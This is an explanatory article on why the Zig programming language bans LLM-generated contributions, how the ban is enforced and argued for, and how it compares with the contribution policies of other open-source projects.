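# Andrew Kelley on Zig's ban on AI contributions and its move from GitHub to Codeberg

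## Zig, its foundation and the JetBrains interview

In *Zig 2026*, an interview that the software company JetBrains published on 27 May 2026, Andrew Kelley, the creator of the programming language Zig, explained why his project refuses all contributions made with AI. He called them "invariably garbage" and said that they use up his team's limited time for reviewing other people's code, and that the people who send them learn nothing from the review. He also said that Zig had left GitHub, the Microsoft-owned website that hosts much of the world's open-source software, because its automated testing had stopped working for the project. Zig moved to Codeberg, which a German nonprofit runs.

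AI here means large language models (LLMs), such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, which generate text or code. Zig is open source, so anyone may read its code, copy it and propose changes to it. The ban applies to proposing changes.

### The language and its users

Zig is a systems programming language, designed for software that has to control the machine closely, such as databases, operating systems and the programs inside small devices. Kelley wants it to replace C, which dates from the 1970s and is the established language for such work. In Zig, as in C, the programmer decides when a program takes and releases memory. Many newer languages do this automatically, which causes pauses that the programmer cannot fully control.

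Zig grew out of Kelley's trouble with such pauses, among other things. He had been trying to write a digital audio workstation, a program for recording and mixing music, in which sound that arrives late causes an audible glitch. The language Go was unsuitable because of its automatic memory management. He spent a month on drawing text in Rust, which had not yet reached version 1.0, and then found that every small change caused a cascade of compiler errors. In C++, a typo could corrupt memory and take him weeks to debug. He left his job at the dating site OkCupid in 2018 to work on Zig full-time.

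Several well-known projects depend on Zig. TigerBeetle is a database for financial transactions that reserves all the memory it will need when it starts, which keeps its response times predictable. Ghostty is a terminal emulator, the window in which programmers type commands. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, is also a large donor to Zig. Uber uses Zig's tools for cross-compilation, building a program on one kind of computer to run on another. Go can cross-compile its own code but not the C code that many Go programs include, which Zig's built-in C compiler can handle. Kelley also named Bun, a program for running JavaScript, whose makers had recently sold it to Anthropic, the company behind Claude.

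Zig nonetheless remains a niche language. In *Zig creator seeks 'uncompromising perfection' before blessing 1.0*, an article for the technology site The Register, Anderson (2026) reported that it ranked 82nd in RedMonk's list of programming languages, but fourth in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey by the share of users who want to keep using it.

After more than ten years, Zig still has no version 1.0. Kelley treats 1.0 as a promise of backward compatibility, meaning that code written for it will work with every later release. He wants the language to last fifty years and does not want to lock in a design he might regret. According to JetBrains' *Why Zig Isn't 1.0 (Yet)* (2026), the delay holds back adoption because many companies wait for a 1.0 before they adopt a language, and Kelley expects adoption to jump when it comes.

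The latest release is 0.17.0, which Linuxiac's *Zig 0.17 Programming Language Lands With Reworked Build System* reported on 4 October 2026. The Zig Software Foundation's *0.17.0 Release Notes* list 925 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 206 contributors over five months. Later in October the team made a change that a 1.0 promise would have ruled out. Zig used to have fixed rules for the order in which it evaluated any mix of operators, much as arithmetic multiplies before it adds. The compiler now rejects the more confusing mixes until the programmer adds parentheses. The Zig Software Foundation's *Devlog* (2026) reports that this affected 353 of the more than one million lines in Zig's own code, but every other Zig project has to check its code too.

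### How a change enters the project

The change to operators is also an example of how outsiders contribute to an open-source project. The process usually starts with an issue, which is a public bug report or proposal. Someone then edits a copy of the code and submits the edit as a pull request, which the maintainers can accept or refuse. The issue proposing the operator change dated from February 2016, and a contributor who goes by CMDRZero wrote the code more than ten years later.

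Servers then build the changed code and run the project's tests on it, which is called continuous integration (CI). Zig needs a lot of CI because its compiler has to work on many combinations of processor and operating system, and a change that is harmless on one can break another. Passing the tests shows only that the change broke nothing they cover. To judge whether the change is a good idea and whether other people will be able to maintain the code, a maintainer has to do a code review, which means reading the change, commenting on it and often asking for revisions. Once satisfied, the maintainer merges the change, adding it to the main copy of the code.

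Adding servers makes testing faster, and anyone can write a pull request. Review is harder to expand because reviewing and merging changes falls to the core team, a group of trusted people who are either paid or volunteers. The Zig Software Foundation lists fifteen of them. A useful change can wait a long time for review. For example, Leo Emar-Kar opened a pull request in 2025 that helps programmers catch a common memory error, and it didn't reach the main code until 2026.

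GitHub and Codeberg are both code forges, websites that host code together with its issues and pull requests. A project that moves from one to the other has to rebuild much of the setup just described. Contributors whose work the maintainers refuse can keep a fork, a separately maintained copy of the code, and the original project is then "upstream" of them. Zig's MIT licence allows this and requires little more than that copies include the licence text. The AI ban therefore restricts what goes into upstream Zig but doesn't stop anyone from using AI on a fork or on a program written in Zig.

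### The foundation and its money

Kelley set up the Zig Software Foundation (ZSF) in 2020 to pay for work on the language. It is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, and has no investors. Kelley contrasts it with the Rust Foundation, a 501(c)(6), the category for business leagues, in which large companies pool money for a project they all rely on. ZSF's mission statement commits it to advancing the language, supporting its community and educating students. Kelley relies on the educational goal when he defends the AI ban.

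Kelley (2025), in *2025 Financial Report and Fundraiser*, gave ZSF's income for 2024 as $670,673 and its spending as $520,749, divided as follows.

| Spending in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors, at $60 an hour | $306,362 | 58.8% |
| Kelley's salary | $154,263 | 29.6% |
| Accounting | $18,464 | 3.5% |
| CI and website | $14,987 | 2.9% |
| Taxes | $13,089 | 2.5% |
| Travel | $6,956 | 1.3% |
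| Gifts to other open-source projects | $5,846 | 1.1% |
| Bank fees | $782 | 0.2% |

By these figures, contractors received 59% of spending in 2024, or 88% together with Kelley's own salary. Both shares are below the 91% that Kelley recalled in the interview as having gone to contractors "last year". In its financial report, ZSF gives 92% for "paying contributors", without saying what that includes. Adding taxes to the 88% brings it to 91%, and adding gifts to other projects brings it to 92%. *Zero's Fundraiser*, ZSF's fundraising page, gives the figure as 92% of income, which cannot be right, since that would be more than ZSF spent that year. Kelley may have been thinking of 2025, or may have included his own pay. The figures do support the broader claim that nearly all the money pays people to work on Zig.

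The year before, contractors had received $308,103 and Kelley $102,000, according to *2024 Financial Report and Fundraiser* (Kelley, 2024). So most of the growth in spending in 2024 went to Kelley's salary, while the budget for contractors stayed flat. In the interview, he said the board had set his pay at the median for a senior software engineer in New York, and that he did not need more.

He also said that ZSF has one employee, himself, and about five contractors paid full-time. The 2024 budget would not have covered that many people. It paid for about 5,100 hours at $60 an hour, roughly the working year of two or three people. TigerBeetle and the software company Synadia pledged another $512,000 in October 2025, according to a thread on Ziggit, a forum for Zig users, and Hashimoto has since added to his earlier pledge. The paid team is still very small, and Kelley wants to keep it that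 way, so the shortage of reviewers he cites against AI contributions is partly his own choice. Asked what he would do with $100 million, he said he would put it in the bank and never have to raise funds again. He might hire a few more people, but more than ten would be "pushing it", because he has neither the skill nor the desire to manage a large staff.

### Kelley's authority and the donors

Kelley is president of ZSF, one of its three board members, and Zig's "benevolent dictator for life", the programmers' term for the person who has the last word on a project, usually its founder. His first argument for this arrangement is about design. Two users may have reasonable needs that cannot both fit into one language. A committee will look for a compromise, partly out of courtesy, but Kelley thinks the compromise often serves the project worse than letting one side lose.

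His other argument is that money corrupts any organisation it flows through, and that one strong leader can resist donors where a democratic body would give way, provided the leader wants to. He concedes that a lot depends on that condition. He said that a good monarch can have a bad heir, and that before he retires Zig will need a democratic structure that money cannot capture, though he did not say what it would look like.

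For now he relies on having many donors. He said sponsors can open issues, send pull requests and join discussions like anyone else, but have no private channel to him. He could tell any one of them, "I'm sorry, but we will not do what you say", and ZSF would survive losing the money. The 2024 accounts narrowly support this. Hashimoto, the largest single donor, gave $150,000, or 22% of income. Without that gift, income would have fallen less than $100 short of spending, though ZSF would have had nothing left over for the following year. Bun and TigerBeetle, which had both built their products on Zig, gave $60,000 each. The largest line in the accounts, $170,656 through GitHub Sponsors, came from many people and companies who each gave less than $1,000 a month.

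By September 2025, ZSF's finances looked weaker. Kelley wrote that donations had been slowly declining and that regular income would not be enough to renew everyone's contract. Hashimoto's next payment would fund another year. ZSF would probably have survived losing a big donor at that point, but with fewer paid reviewers. That risk puts pressure on ZSF, even if no donor has tried to use it. It matters for the AI ban because some of the money has come from companies with a stake in AI, including Bun, which now belongs to an AI developer, and ZML, which sells software for running AI models.

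### When the interview took place, and how the press reported it

Kelley gave the interview between December 2025 and mid-April 2026, well before JetBrains released it. He calls the sale of Bun recent, and the programmer Willison (2026) dates that sale to December 2025. Kelley also calls version 0.16 of Zig "upcoming" and proposes a race between its release and the video's. The Zig Software Foundation's *News* page dates 0.16.0 to 14 April 2026, six weeks before the video appeared, and in a Ziggit thread, *Andrew Kelley Interview with JetBrains channel*, a viewer congratulated him on winning. In the interview, Kelley describes Bun as a Zig project, but its developers have since rewritten it in Rust.

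Vitaly Bragilevsky, who is in charge of the Rust ecosystem at JetBrains, conducted the interview. Anderson found it disjointed, perhaps because of the editing. One viewer on Ziggit complained that Bragilevsky mostly asked Kelley to repeat posts from Zig's blog. This makes the hour dull for anyone who has read the posts, but it also lets readers compare much of what Kelley said with a written version.

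The Register and Business Insider covered the interview in late May, and Slashdot's *Zig Bans AI Code Contributions Because They're 'Invariably Garbage'* passed on Business Insider's account on 31 May. The ban was already in force, and Willison had quoted its wording on 30 April, though the Slashdot headline makes it sound new.

Other retellings misrepresented Kelley's argument. Maruccia's *Zig project leader says AI-generated code contributions are "invariably garbage"*, published on the technology site TechSpot, had a subheading that said "contributor poker" has negative value. Kelley had said this about AI contributions. Contributor poker is the Zig team's name for its practice of spending review time on the people most likely to become valuable contributors. InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview* (2026), published in September, summarised him as saying that automated submissions lower the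 quality of the codebase. Kelley did say that some AI-written code had probably slipped past the reviewers, but his main complaint was about submissions that are never accepted. The team reads them, asks for several rounds of revisions and then gives up, while other contributors wait.

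## What the AI rule forbids and how it is enforced

The ban on AI is part of Zig's *Code of Conduct*, which also covers harassment and off-topic talk. The copy online in July 2026 has seven clauses on AI. The first bans any LLM-generated content, whether code or prose. The next three bar contributors from paraphrasing an LLM's output, having an LLM edit their writing (even for spelling and grammar), or having one translate it.

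The clause on brainstorming goes further, because it applies even when the contributor writes every word. Someone who asks a chatbot how to answer a comment on the issue tracker and then writes the answer themselves has still broken the rule. Of the last two clauses, one bans using LLMs to find bugs and the other bans any discussion of using chatbots.

The code of conduct applies to Zig's pages on Codeberg, which hold its code, issues and pull requests; its channel on the chat network Libera.chat; and the Zulip chat where people discuss the development of Zig. Anyone may start another Zig community with other rules. According to the *AI/LLM Policy Updates* of the forum Ziggit, members may not post AI-written text there but may use AI for plain translation. They may also share projects made with AI if they label them, unless the moderators judge a project to be "slop" or "vibe-coded", which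 roughly means that an AI wrote it and nobody checked it carefully.

### Four cases

The first clause bans LLM-written patches (changes to Zig's code), even if the sender has read every line, tested the patch and said where it came from.

If a programmer writes a patch by hand but has an LLM correct the English in the description, the description breaks the rule even though the code doesn't. The programmer could have left the mistakes in or used an ordinary spell checker, which is not an LLM.

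The rule bans a bug report if an LLM found the bug, even when a person wrote the whole report. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to look for errors in Zig's standard library, confirm that one of them crashes a program, and write the report alone. The report would be true and useful, but the rule would still ban it, and there is no exception for security flaws. How much Zig loses by this depends on how good LLMs are at finding bugs. Reviewers have the least chance of enforcing this clause, since a short program that makes the compiler crash looks the same whoever found it.

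Zig encourages English but does not require it. People are welcome to post in their native language, and readers can translate the posts with any tool they like, including an LLM. A Japanese speaker may therefore post in Japanese, but may not post an LLM's English translation. The advantage of this rule is that the author's own words stay on the page, so a reader who doubts a translation can go back to them.

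The moderators of Reddit's main forum for open-source software barred AI projects in October 2026 and told people who don't speak English to find another community, because they could not tell AI writing from AI translation. Help Net Security's *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* (2026) quotes one of the moderators objecting to this. Zig's clause avoids the problem but makes more work for the reader.

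### How the rule grew

Until 1 October 2025, Zig's code of conduct was a file in its code repository and had no clause about AI. In *these documents belong elsewhere* (2025), the note recording the file's deletion, Kelley explained that it should go on the website because a code repository "doesn't dictate social norms". The AI rule existed by 26 November, when Kelley announced the move in *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025), which mentions a "strict no LLM / no AI policy" and links to three violations of it. Kelley may have added the rule to the website in those eight weeks, or it may already have existed somewhere other than the code of conduct.

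The version of the rule that Willison quoted on 30 April 2026 had three lines. It banned using LLMs for issues, pull requests and comments on the bug tracker, including to translate them. It did not define how much help from an LLM counted as using one.

The day before, Loris Cro had set out the reasons for the ban in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026). Cro is ZSF's vice-president of community and shares moderation with Kelley. In a Ziggit thread of the same name, a user called the policy "very vague" and asked whether it covered code that an LLM had only checked, or ideas that came out of a conversation with one. A reply on behalf of the Zig team said contributors could do what they liked in private while thinking a problem through, though they would do best to avoid LLMs. It also said that presenting an LLM's output as advice worth following, or as one's own opinion, would bring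 an instant ban.

The longer version settles most of these questions and is stricter than the reply. A contributor may still think with an LLM in private but may not bring the results to the project. Zig had adopted this version by 2 June, when *Zig interdit les contributions de code généré par l'IA*, an article on the French programming site Developpez, listed paraphrase, editing, brainstorming and debugging among the banned uses. Only the longer wording was new, though the article describes the whole rule as new, so the team seems to have rewritten the rule in May or early June.

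Kelley recorded the JetBrains interview before that, so he was defending the short version. He complained in it about reworded chatbot replies, which explains the later clause on paraphrase. He gave no reasons for banning the use of LLMs to find bugs, or for banning discussion of LLMs. Cro had written in his April post that the team planned to adjust the policy as it learned more, and the first adjustment made the policy stricter.

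### How reviewers catch AI use

Reviewers mostly recognise AI use by how a contributor behaves during code review. In the usual pattern Kelley describes in *Zig 2026*, a reviewer comments on a pull request and the contributor pastes the comments into a chatbot. Because copying the answer directly would be too obvious, the contributor rewords it or tells the chatbot to sound human. This can go on for several rounds, until the contributor does something that, in Kelley's experience, no person would do in response to that feedback.

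Cro gives a similar account. Some pull requests looked fine at first, and some contributors said they had used no LLM, but the discussion that followed showed they were passing on a chatbot's mistakes. Other cases were obvious from the start, including patches that did not compile and first-time pull requests of ten thousand lines.

According to the team's reply in the Ziggit thread, if reviewers suspect that someone is using an LLM to write code or to argue about a problem, they close the pull request and ban the person from the repository. The code of conduct describes no appeal process. Discussing the code of conduct, or publicly accusing anyone of breaking it, is also forbidden in the three places where it applies. Someone who wants to contest a ban can write to Kelley or complain elsewhere.

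Kelley admits that detection is "not always easy" and that some AI-written work has probably got in. He was more confident in a comment that Willison quoted on 30 April, where he wrote that people's mistakes are fundamentally different from an LLM's and easy to tell apart. He also wrote that people used to working with AI agents have a "digital smell" that they don't notice themselves, like a smoker entering a room of non-smokers. He said he was not telling anyone to stop smoking, only "not to smoke in my house", which in this comparison means not using AI in contributions to Zig.

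The comparison is flawed because non-smokers never learn about the smokers they fail to notice. Kelley's reviewers know roughly how many people they have caught, but they would have to test themselves on patches of known origin to find out how many they missed or how often they were wrong. His point about mistakes will also weaken as models make fewer of them.

The team also often detects AI use late. By the time a contributor's replies reveal it, the team has spent several rounds of review on the pull request, which is the time the ban is supposed to save. The rule saves time on people who admit to using AI, leave obvious traces, or read the rule and stay away, but it saves much less on those who hide their AI use.

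Kelley had hoped that leaving GitHub would reduce violations. In Zig's announcement of the move, he partly blamed GitHub for them because it pushed a feature that files issues with Copilot, its AI assistant. In the interview, after the move, he still called the flow of violations "pretty relentless".

### Why ban all of it?

Kelley argued for a total ban, saying that a rule without exceptions is easy to enforce. If Zig accepted only good AI contributions, he said, he would have to judge which ones were good.

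The Ziggit moderators' experience partly supports him. They said they changed their earlier policy partly because people kept asking them to rule on how much AI was acceptable in a particular project. Under the new policy, they still have to decide which projects are slop. Some members immediately asked for a definition of slop, and others doubted that anyone could write one.

LLVM, the compiler toolkit that Zig still partly relies on, also received a growing number of what it calls nuisance contributions during 2025, but it chose to judge AI-assisted contributions individually rather than ban them. Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions* describes the rule. Contributors may use any tool, provided that they read and review the output before asking anyone else to, label changes that contain a lot of it, and can answer questions about their work.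 LLVM agrees with Kelley that passing a reviewer's feedback to an LLM teaches nobody anything, but its rule is aimed only at contributors who don't understand their patches. A reviewer often has to start reviewing a patch to find out whether its contributor understands it, so LLVM's rule can take up the time that Zig is trying to save.

Zig's rule requires judgement too. Kelley already has to decide whether a patch is good. Under the ban he also has to decide whether an LLM wrote it, and the code may not show that. His claim that the rule is easy to enforce therefore holds when AI use is obvious or admitted, but is weak in other cases.

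One Ziggit member gave a different reason for a total ban, arguing that people who want an entirely AI-free project can build one on Zig only if Zig itself has no AI-written code, while people who want to use AI can do so either way. Another member pointed out that an entirely AI-free project isn't possible for now, because Zig uses LLVM for release builds and LLVM accepts AI-assisted code. The reply was that Zig won't always depend on LLVM. Replacing it is one of Kelley's long-running projects, though he gave other reasons for that in the interview.

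### The objections, and Cro's reply

Reviewers cannot verify how someone wrote a patch, so the rule burdens honest people most. The operating system Redox has a similar ban. OSnews' *Redox bans code regurgitated by “AI”* quotes the policy, under which Redox closes anything "clearly labelled" as LLM-generated and bans people who try to get round the rule. A contributor who labels such work is certain to have it rejected, while one who hides its origin is punished only if somebody notices, though the penalty is then worse. Zig's rule creates the same incentive, even for careful programmers, who may well get their patches accepted if they lie about using an LLM.

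Reviewers may also accuse the wrong person. In the Ziggit thread, the user who had called the policy vague worried that reviewers might become suspicious of certain punctuation, unusually thorough tests or comments that are "a little too articulate". Careful human programmers also write thorough tests. Nobody in the thread reported a wrongful ban, but that is weak evidence that wrongful bans never happen, because someone wrongly banned could not raise it in the project's own spaces.

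The rule also affects people who rely on AI to write. Zig largely addresses this for people who don't write English well by welcoming posts in any language. That helps less for a programmer with dyslexia who uses an LLM to clean up spelling. The editing clause has no exception for disability, although the same code of conduct ends by promising to make the space welcoming regardless of disability. The programmer can post the uncorrected text, and the clause implies that the team would prefer to read it that way, but some people will find that harder to do than others.

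Cro thinks critics who focus on detection have "completely missed the point". He bases his argument on contributor poker, the practice of betting review time on promising people. The team receives more pull requests than it can review, so it has to pass over some anyway. In its experience, people who use LLMs are less likely to become contributors it can trust. Cro accepts that someone could in theory use LLMs and be a valuable contributor, but he thinks it irrational to search for that person when plenty of others without that risk are waiting.

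This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can verify the rule. A filter that catches only some LLM users still leaves a better pool of people to bet on, just as a card player can profit from reading opponents correctly most of the time. Lying about AI use is also a reason for distrust, and in its replies on Ziggit the team treats lying as worse than the use itself. But Cro's argument only supports putting a suspected LLM user at the back of the queue. The team goes further by banning suspected users, and a mistaken ban harms a contributor more than a delayed review does.

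Another Ziggit member proposed keeping the ban for newcomers but letting maintainers exempt contributors who had proved themselves. By then the team would no longer be taking a chance on strangers. Kelley's worry about having to judge would apply less to such an exemption, since he would be deciding about a few people he already knew. The July 2026 rule does not include one.

### Filtering people instead

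In the interview, Kelley ended his answer about how he detects AI-written work by saying that the current policy "allows anyone to contribute" and that Zig might need a stronger filter on who may contribute. The team had already mentioned one in the Ziggit thread, an invite tree in which existing contributors bring in new ones. It compared this to Mitchell Hashimoto's system for Ghostty, where contributors need someone to vouch for them. The team expected an invite tree to reduce pull requests, though probably not by enough to let it give each one full attention. One reply said it would be a bad sign if Zig stopped being open to newcomers and relied only on people it already trusted.

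By July 2026 Zig had adopted a filter of this kind for language proposals but apparently not for code. Under the code of conduct, anyone who wants to change the language must persuade a core team member to file the proposal and champion it, because the team is not interested in "drive-by" suggestions. The October 2025 version had no such clause. The code of conduct does not require anyone to get permission before sending a pull request.

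Other projects have gone further. Andreas Kling announced new rules for the web browser Ladybird on 5 June 2026 in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird* (Kling, 2026). The Godot Foundation followed on 30 June with *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), which covers the game engine Godot. Firefox changed its rules in mid-November, as the Czech technology site Root.cz reported, and Mozilla's *How To Contribute Code To Firefox* gives the current rules.

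| Project | Who may send code | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zig | Anyone | Banned |
| Ladybird | Maintainers only | Allowed; the developers use it every day |
| Godot | Anyone, but people with three or fewer merged pull requests need permission for new features and major restructuring | Menial tasks only, with disclosure |
| Firefox | Anyone for bugs marked as good first ones; otherwise only the person assigned to the bug | Allowed; the sender is accountable for the result |

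Kling starts from a problem that Kelley would recognise. A substantial patch used to take substantial effort, which was a fair sign of good faith. AI has made such patches easy to produce, so a maintainer can now infer little about the sender from them. Kling's solution is nearly the reverse of Kelley's. He considers it "beside the point" whether a person typed the code, and cares about who will answer for it once it is in the browser. Ladybird closed all open public pull requests and will not accept patches by email, in issues or through forks either.

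Ladybird's rule works without detecting AI use, but it ends the process by which outsiders become maintainers. Kling acknowledges that many of Ladybird's own developers started by sending patches to projects they cared about. Zig accepts outside contributions largely to find and train such people, and its AI ban is meant to protect that process, so adopting Ladybird's rule would defeat the ban's purpose.

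Restricting outside contributions also doesn't settle whom to trust. Kling worries about attackers who patiently earn a project's confidence. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, points out that in two well-known attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from accounts that were already trusted. Chiang thinks that limits on outsiders reduce the volume of bad submissions, and that projects lack people to review code and better control over who holds which permissions. In 2026, after Zig had left, GitHub began letting maintainers reserve pull requests for approved collaborators, according to Chiang.

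Godot's reasons are the closest to Zig's. The Godot Foundation writes that reviewing is tedious, but that volunteers find it rewarding when it teaches someone who may become a maintainer, and demoralising when their feedback goes to a machine. New contributors are to learn the code through bug fixes and documentation before attempting anything large. The foundation also announced a partial ban on AI. Contributors may use AI for things like code completion but not to generate "substantial" pieces of code, and they may post machine translations of text that a person wrote. Godot will have to decide what counts as substantial, a decision Kelley did not want to make for Zig.

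At Firefox the main concern is wasted work. A bug report may be years old and no longer matter, or the team may not want the proposed fix, and Mozilla notes that AI makes it easy to produce a patch without knowing any of this. When contributors have to ask first, a maintainer can say no before there is code to review. The exception for good first bugs is a weak spot, because an LLM can easily make such small changes. Mozilla's *Firefox AI Coding Policy* asks newcomers to take these bugs only if they intend to learn and keep contributing, and Mozilla has to rely on their honesty. Not all contributors have welcomed the new procedure. Root.cz reports that a proposal to make the wording friendlier without changing the requirements was turned down.

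These filters depend mostly on facts that a maintainer can look up, such as how many pull requests someone has had merged or whether a bug has an assignee, while Zig's reviewers have to infer how a stranger wrote a patch. But Ladybird, Godot and Firefox also hold back newcomers who have never used an LLM, which Zig does not. If Kelley adds the stronger filter he spoke of, Zig will hold them back too, and its reviewers will have less need to guess who is using AI.

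### Training AI on Zig's code

The interviewer said Kelley's position was contradictory because Zig's MIT licence lets anyone use its code, including companies that train AI on it, while Zig refuses what the resulting models produce. "It's ironic, isn't it," Kelley answered, and said he had no issue with it. He regards Zig as a gift with no strings attached. He dislikes some of what AI companies do but doesn't mind them using Zig to do it, and he takes any use of Zig as a sign that it is valuable.

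The two policies are compatible because the licence covers what other people may do with copies of Zig, which requires nothing from the team, while the ban limits what the team spends its time reading. Kelley would have to explain a contradiction if he objected to AI as such and still gave AI companies his code, but his case for the ban rests mainly on review time and teaching.

Some Zig users object to AI itself. On Ziggit, one suggested changing the licence to protect Zig from AI companies, and later wrote that sharing code with machines "feels like a betrayal of the human effort". Another member replied that Zig would then no longer really be open source, and that the idea behind it is to give its users freedom.

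Zig's new host, Codeberg, has a more practical complaint about AI training. In *protecting our floss commons from llms*, it writes that it is happy for anyone to download the code it hosts, which takes a single command. But AI companies' crawlers try to read every page on the site, including every filtered view of every issue list, and regularly put its servers under heavy load. Codeberg pays for that traffic, even if Kelley attaches no conditions to the use of his code.

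## Review time and the choice of which contributors to teach

Kelley's main argument for the ban begins with a shortage of reviewers. He said in *Zig 2026* that more than 200 open pull requests were waiting for a small team to read them, and that AI-written patches delay the rest.

The queue was slowing down for other reasons too. In his September 2025 financial report, Kelley gave the average time to merge or refuse a pull request as 16 days over Zig's whole history, 30 days over the past year and two months over the past month. The last figure could be high partly because the team had been clearing out old pull requests. But the average time to close an issue had also risen, from seven months to more than a year. Kelley attributed the slowdown to Zig's growing number of users, who wanted more attention than the core team had time to give.

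Loris Cro describes the same shortage in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* and says that AI has made it worse. Neither he nor Kelley says how many pull requests come from LLM users or how many hours the team spends on them, so it is hard to tell how much worse. Cro admits that some good pull requests have gone unreviewed for long periods and that Zig may have lost valuable contributors as a result. One user in the Ziggit thread on his essay had concluded that it was better to report a simple bug than to send a fix, because the team would notice the report sooner.

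### Betting on the person

The team reviews strangers' patches even though it has little time to spare. Cro writes that a maintainer could often make a change with less effort than it takes to help a contributor get it right. If the team cared only about the code at hand, it would reject imperfect patches and write its own.

Zig's team helps newcomers anyway because most of a contributor's value comes later. Someone who has learned the codebase sends better patches, and the team can trust them to have looked for the best approach, while a stranger might send any solution that passes the tests. The team also expects contributors to stay responsible for their code for a while after it is merged, since some faults only show up then. A few contributors eventually join the core team and review other people's work.

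Cro therefore treats the first review as a bet on the person. He calls this "contributor poker", after the card players' saying "you play the person, not the cards", with the first pull request as the cards. A clumsy patch from someone keen to learn can be a better bet than a perfect one from someone who will never come back.

Kelley divides contributors into people worth teaching and people who send one change and leave. He said AI users are "always in the second category" because they learn nothing from a review and will never join the core team. Cro makes the weaker claim that they are a worse bet than the other contributors waiting for review.

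*You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) examines the AI policies of 209 open-source projects and similarly treats review as an investment under uncertainty. Writing a plausible patch used to take effort, which suggested that the patch might be good and, even if it wasn't, that its author was interested enough to be worth teaching. An LLM can now produce the patch, the explanation and the replies to the reviewer, so maintainers learn less from them. Of the 42 projects that ban AI, 34 cite the burden on maintainers, but only 14 cite contributors' learning, which is central to Zig's case.

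### A worked example

The bet can be written as a formula. A review is worthwhile if

v + pV > c

where v is the value of the patch itself, p is the chance that the newcomer stays, V is the value of their later work if they do, and c is the cost of the review. All the values are in hours of the core team's time, and the numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a review takes three hours and a newcomer who stays saves the team 200 hours of work. Suppose also that the patch itself is worth nothing, because a maintainer could have written it just as quickly. The review then breaks even when p, the chance that the newcomer stays, is 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%.

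| Newcomer | v | p | c | Expected return | Return per hour of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly likely to stay | 0 | 5% | 3 | 10 hours | 3.3 hours |
| Unlikely to stay | 0 | 0.5% | 3 | 1 hour | 0.3 hours |
| Unlikely to stay, useful patch | 2.5 | 0.5% | 3 | 3.5 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Unlikely to stay, quick review | 0 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 hour | 2 hours |

If 5% of newcomers stay, the team still gets back three times the hours it spends on reviews. If only 0.5% stay, it loses two hours per review, though a useful patch or a quick review can turn that loss into a small gain.

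A small gain doesn't justify a review when other patches are waiting, though. If the team has 30 hours for reviews, it can do ten that take three hours each. If it uses one of those reviews on the useful patch instead of on a patch from a newcomer with a 5% chance of staying, its expected return is 3.5 hours instead of ten hours. Cro can therefore call it irrational to review an LLM user's patch even if the patch is good.

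His argument depends on Zig having enough other contributors who are more worth teaching, and it probably does. Zig has 200 open pull requests, and daily.dev's *Best of Zig* (2026) reports that 244 people contributed to version 0.16.0. But the argument would weaken if Zig had more reviewers. If the queue were empty, any contribution whose benefits outweighed the time spent reviewing it would be worth reviewing. Kelley prefers a small team, so the shortage of reviewers is likely to last.

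The formula also treats staying as a single outcome, when it can mean anything from a second patch to years on the core team. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) tracked early contributors to open-source frameworks for building AI agents. Many never contributed again, and most of the loss came in the first 30 days. In one project, whose early contributors were mostly from Microsoft, 69% came back. So the chance of a second patch can be far above 5%, but a second patch is worth far less than 200 hours. A newcomer is much less likely to join the core team, but the value if they do could be thousands of hours.

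### What the critics dispute

Willison asks why a maintainer should spend time reviewing and discussing a patch that an LLM mostly wrote when they could give the same problem to their own LLM. A patch that anyone can generate saves the maintainer very little work. De Deyne (2026), in *Zig's anti-LLM contribution policy*, concludes that a well-written issue may be worth more than such a pull request, since the maintainer can then have the code written to their own taste. He doesn't think a ban makes sense for most projects, but he thinks it suits a programming language, where changes need deep knowledge.

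This point matters less for Zig than for projects that allow AI, because Zig's rule stops its maintainers from using an LLM in this way. Cro also thinks even handwritten patches from newcomers often save the team no time. If v is near zero for everyone, the argument against LLM users in particular must depend on p.

Most of Zig's critics dispute p. One Ziggit user argued that contributors either take care over their work or they don't, whatever tools they use. The user said that copying answers from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, is also a problem, but that people can use the site without copying. Another user thought that the ban shuts out experienced developers who use AI responsibly. In October 2026, blue complained in *The Zig project is going nowhere* that Zig barely distinguishes between someone who submits a thousand lines they haven't read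 and someone who uses an LLM to understand an unfamiliar part of the compiler.

The team's answer is that LLM users are less likely to become trusted contributors. This could be true even if LLMs do no harm. If careless people are more likely to use LLMs, then LLM use is a warning sign, even though some careful people use them too. On Ziggit, the team also made the stronger claim that people who use LLMs gain less insight into a problem because they don't think it through themselves.

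A few careful LLM users need not change the team's mind, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one LLM user in twenty is careful and has a 5% chance of staying, while the others have no chance. The average p is then 0.25%, and a three-hour review returns half an hour on average. The team could question all twenty to find the careful one, but at half an hour each this would take ten hours, more than the seven it could expect to gain from reviewing that person's patch. If five minutes each were enough, the search would take less than two hours and would be worth it.

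If twelve of the twenty were careful, the average p would be 3%, and reviewing all of them would return twice what the team put in. So the case for the ban depends on what share of LLM users are careful, which Zig's team would have trouble measuring. Cro writes that the overwhelming majority of the LLM-based contributions Zig received were misuse of the tool. But that leaves out contributors whose LLM use the team never noticed. They are probably the more careful ones, and may include some of the newcomers the team considers good bets.

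Mentors in Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers to work on open-source projects, have tried questioning contributors about their work. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) read the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators. One interviewee asks contributors why they solved a problem in a particular way and how they checked the result, and treats a failure to answer as a warning sign. Xing and colleagues favour rules that test whether contributors understand their work, because the questioning also teaches them. Under rules about who wrote the code, they found, mentors had to look for clues and seldom found proof.

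But questions don't always work. Another mentor asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer. Some organisations now watch applicants write code over a shared screen, which is harder to fake but takes more time. A mentor whose contributors disclosed their AI use ran extra tests on that work and estimated that this added 20 to 30% to the review. These checks raise c in the formula, and nobody has yet shown that Zig could find its good LLM users without much extra work.

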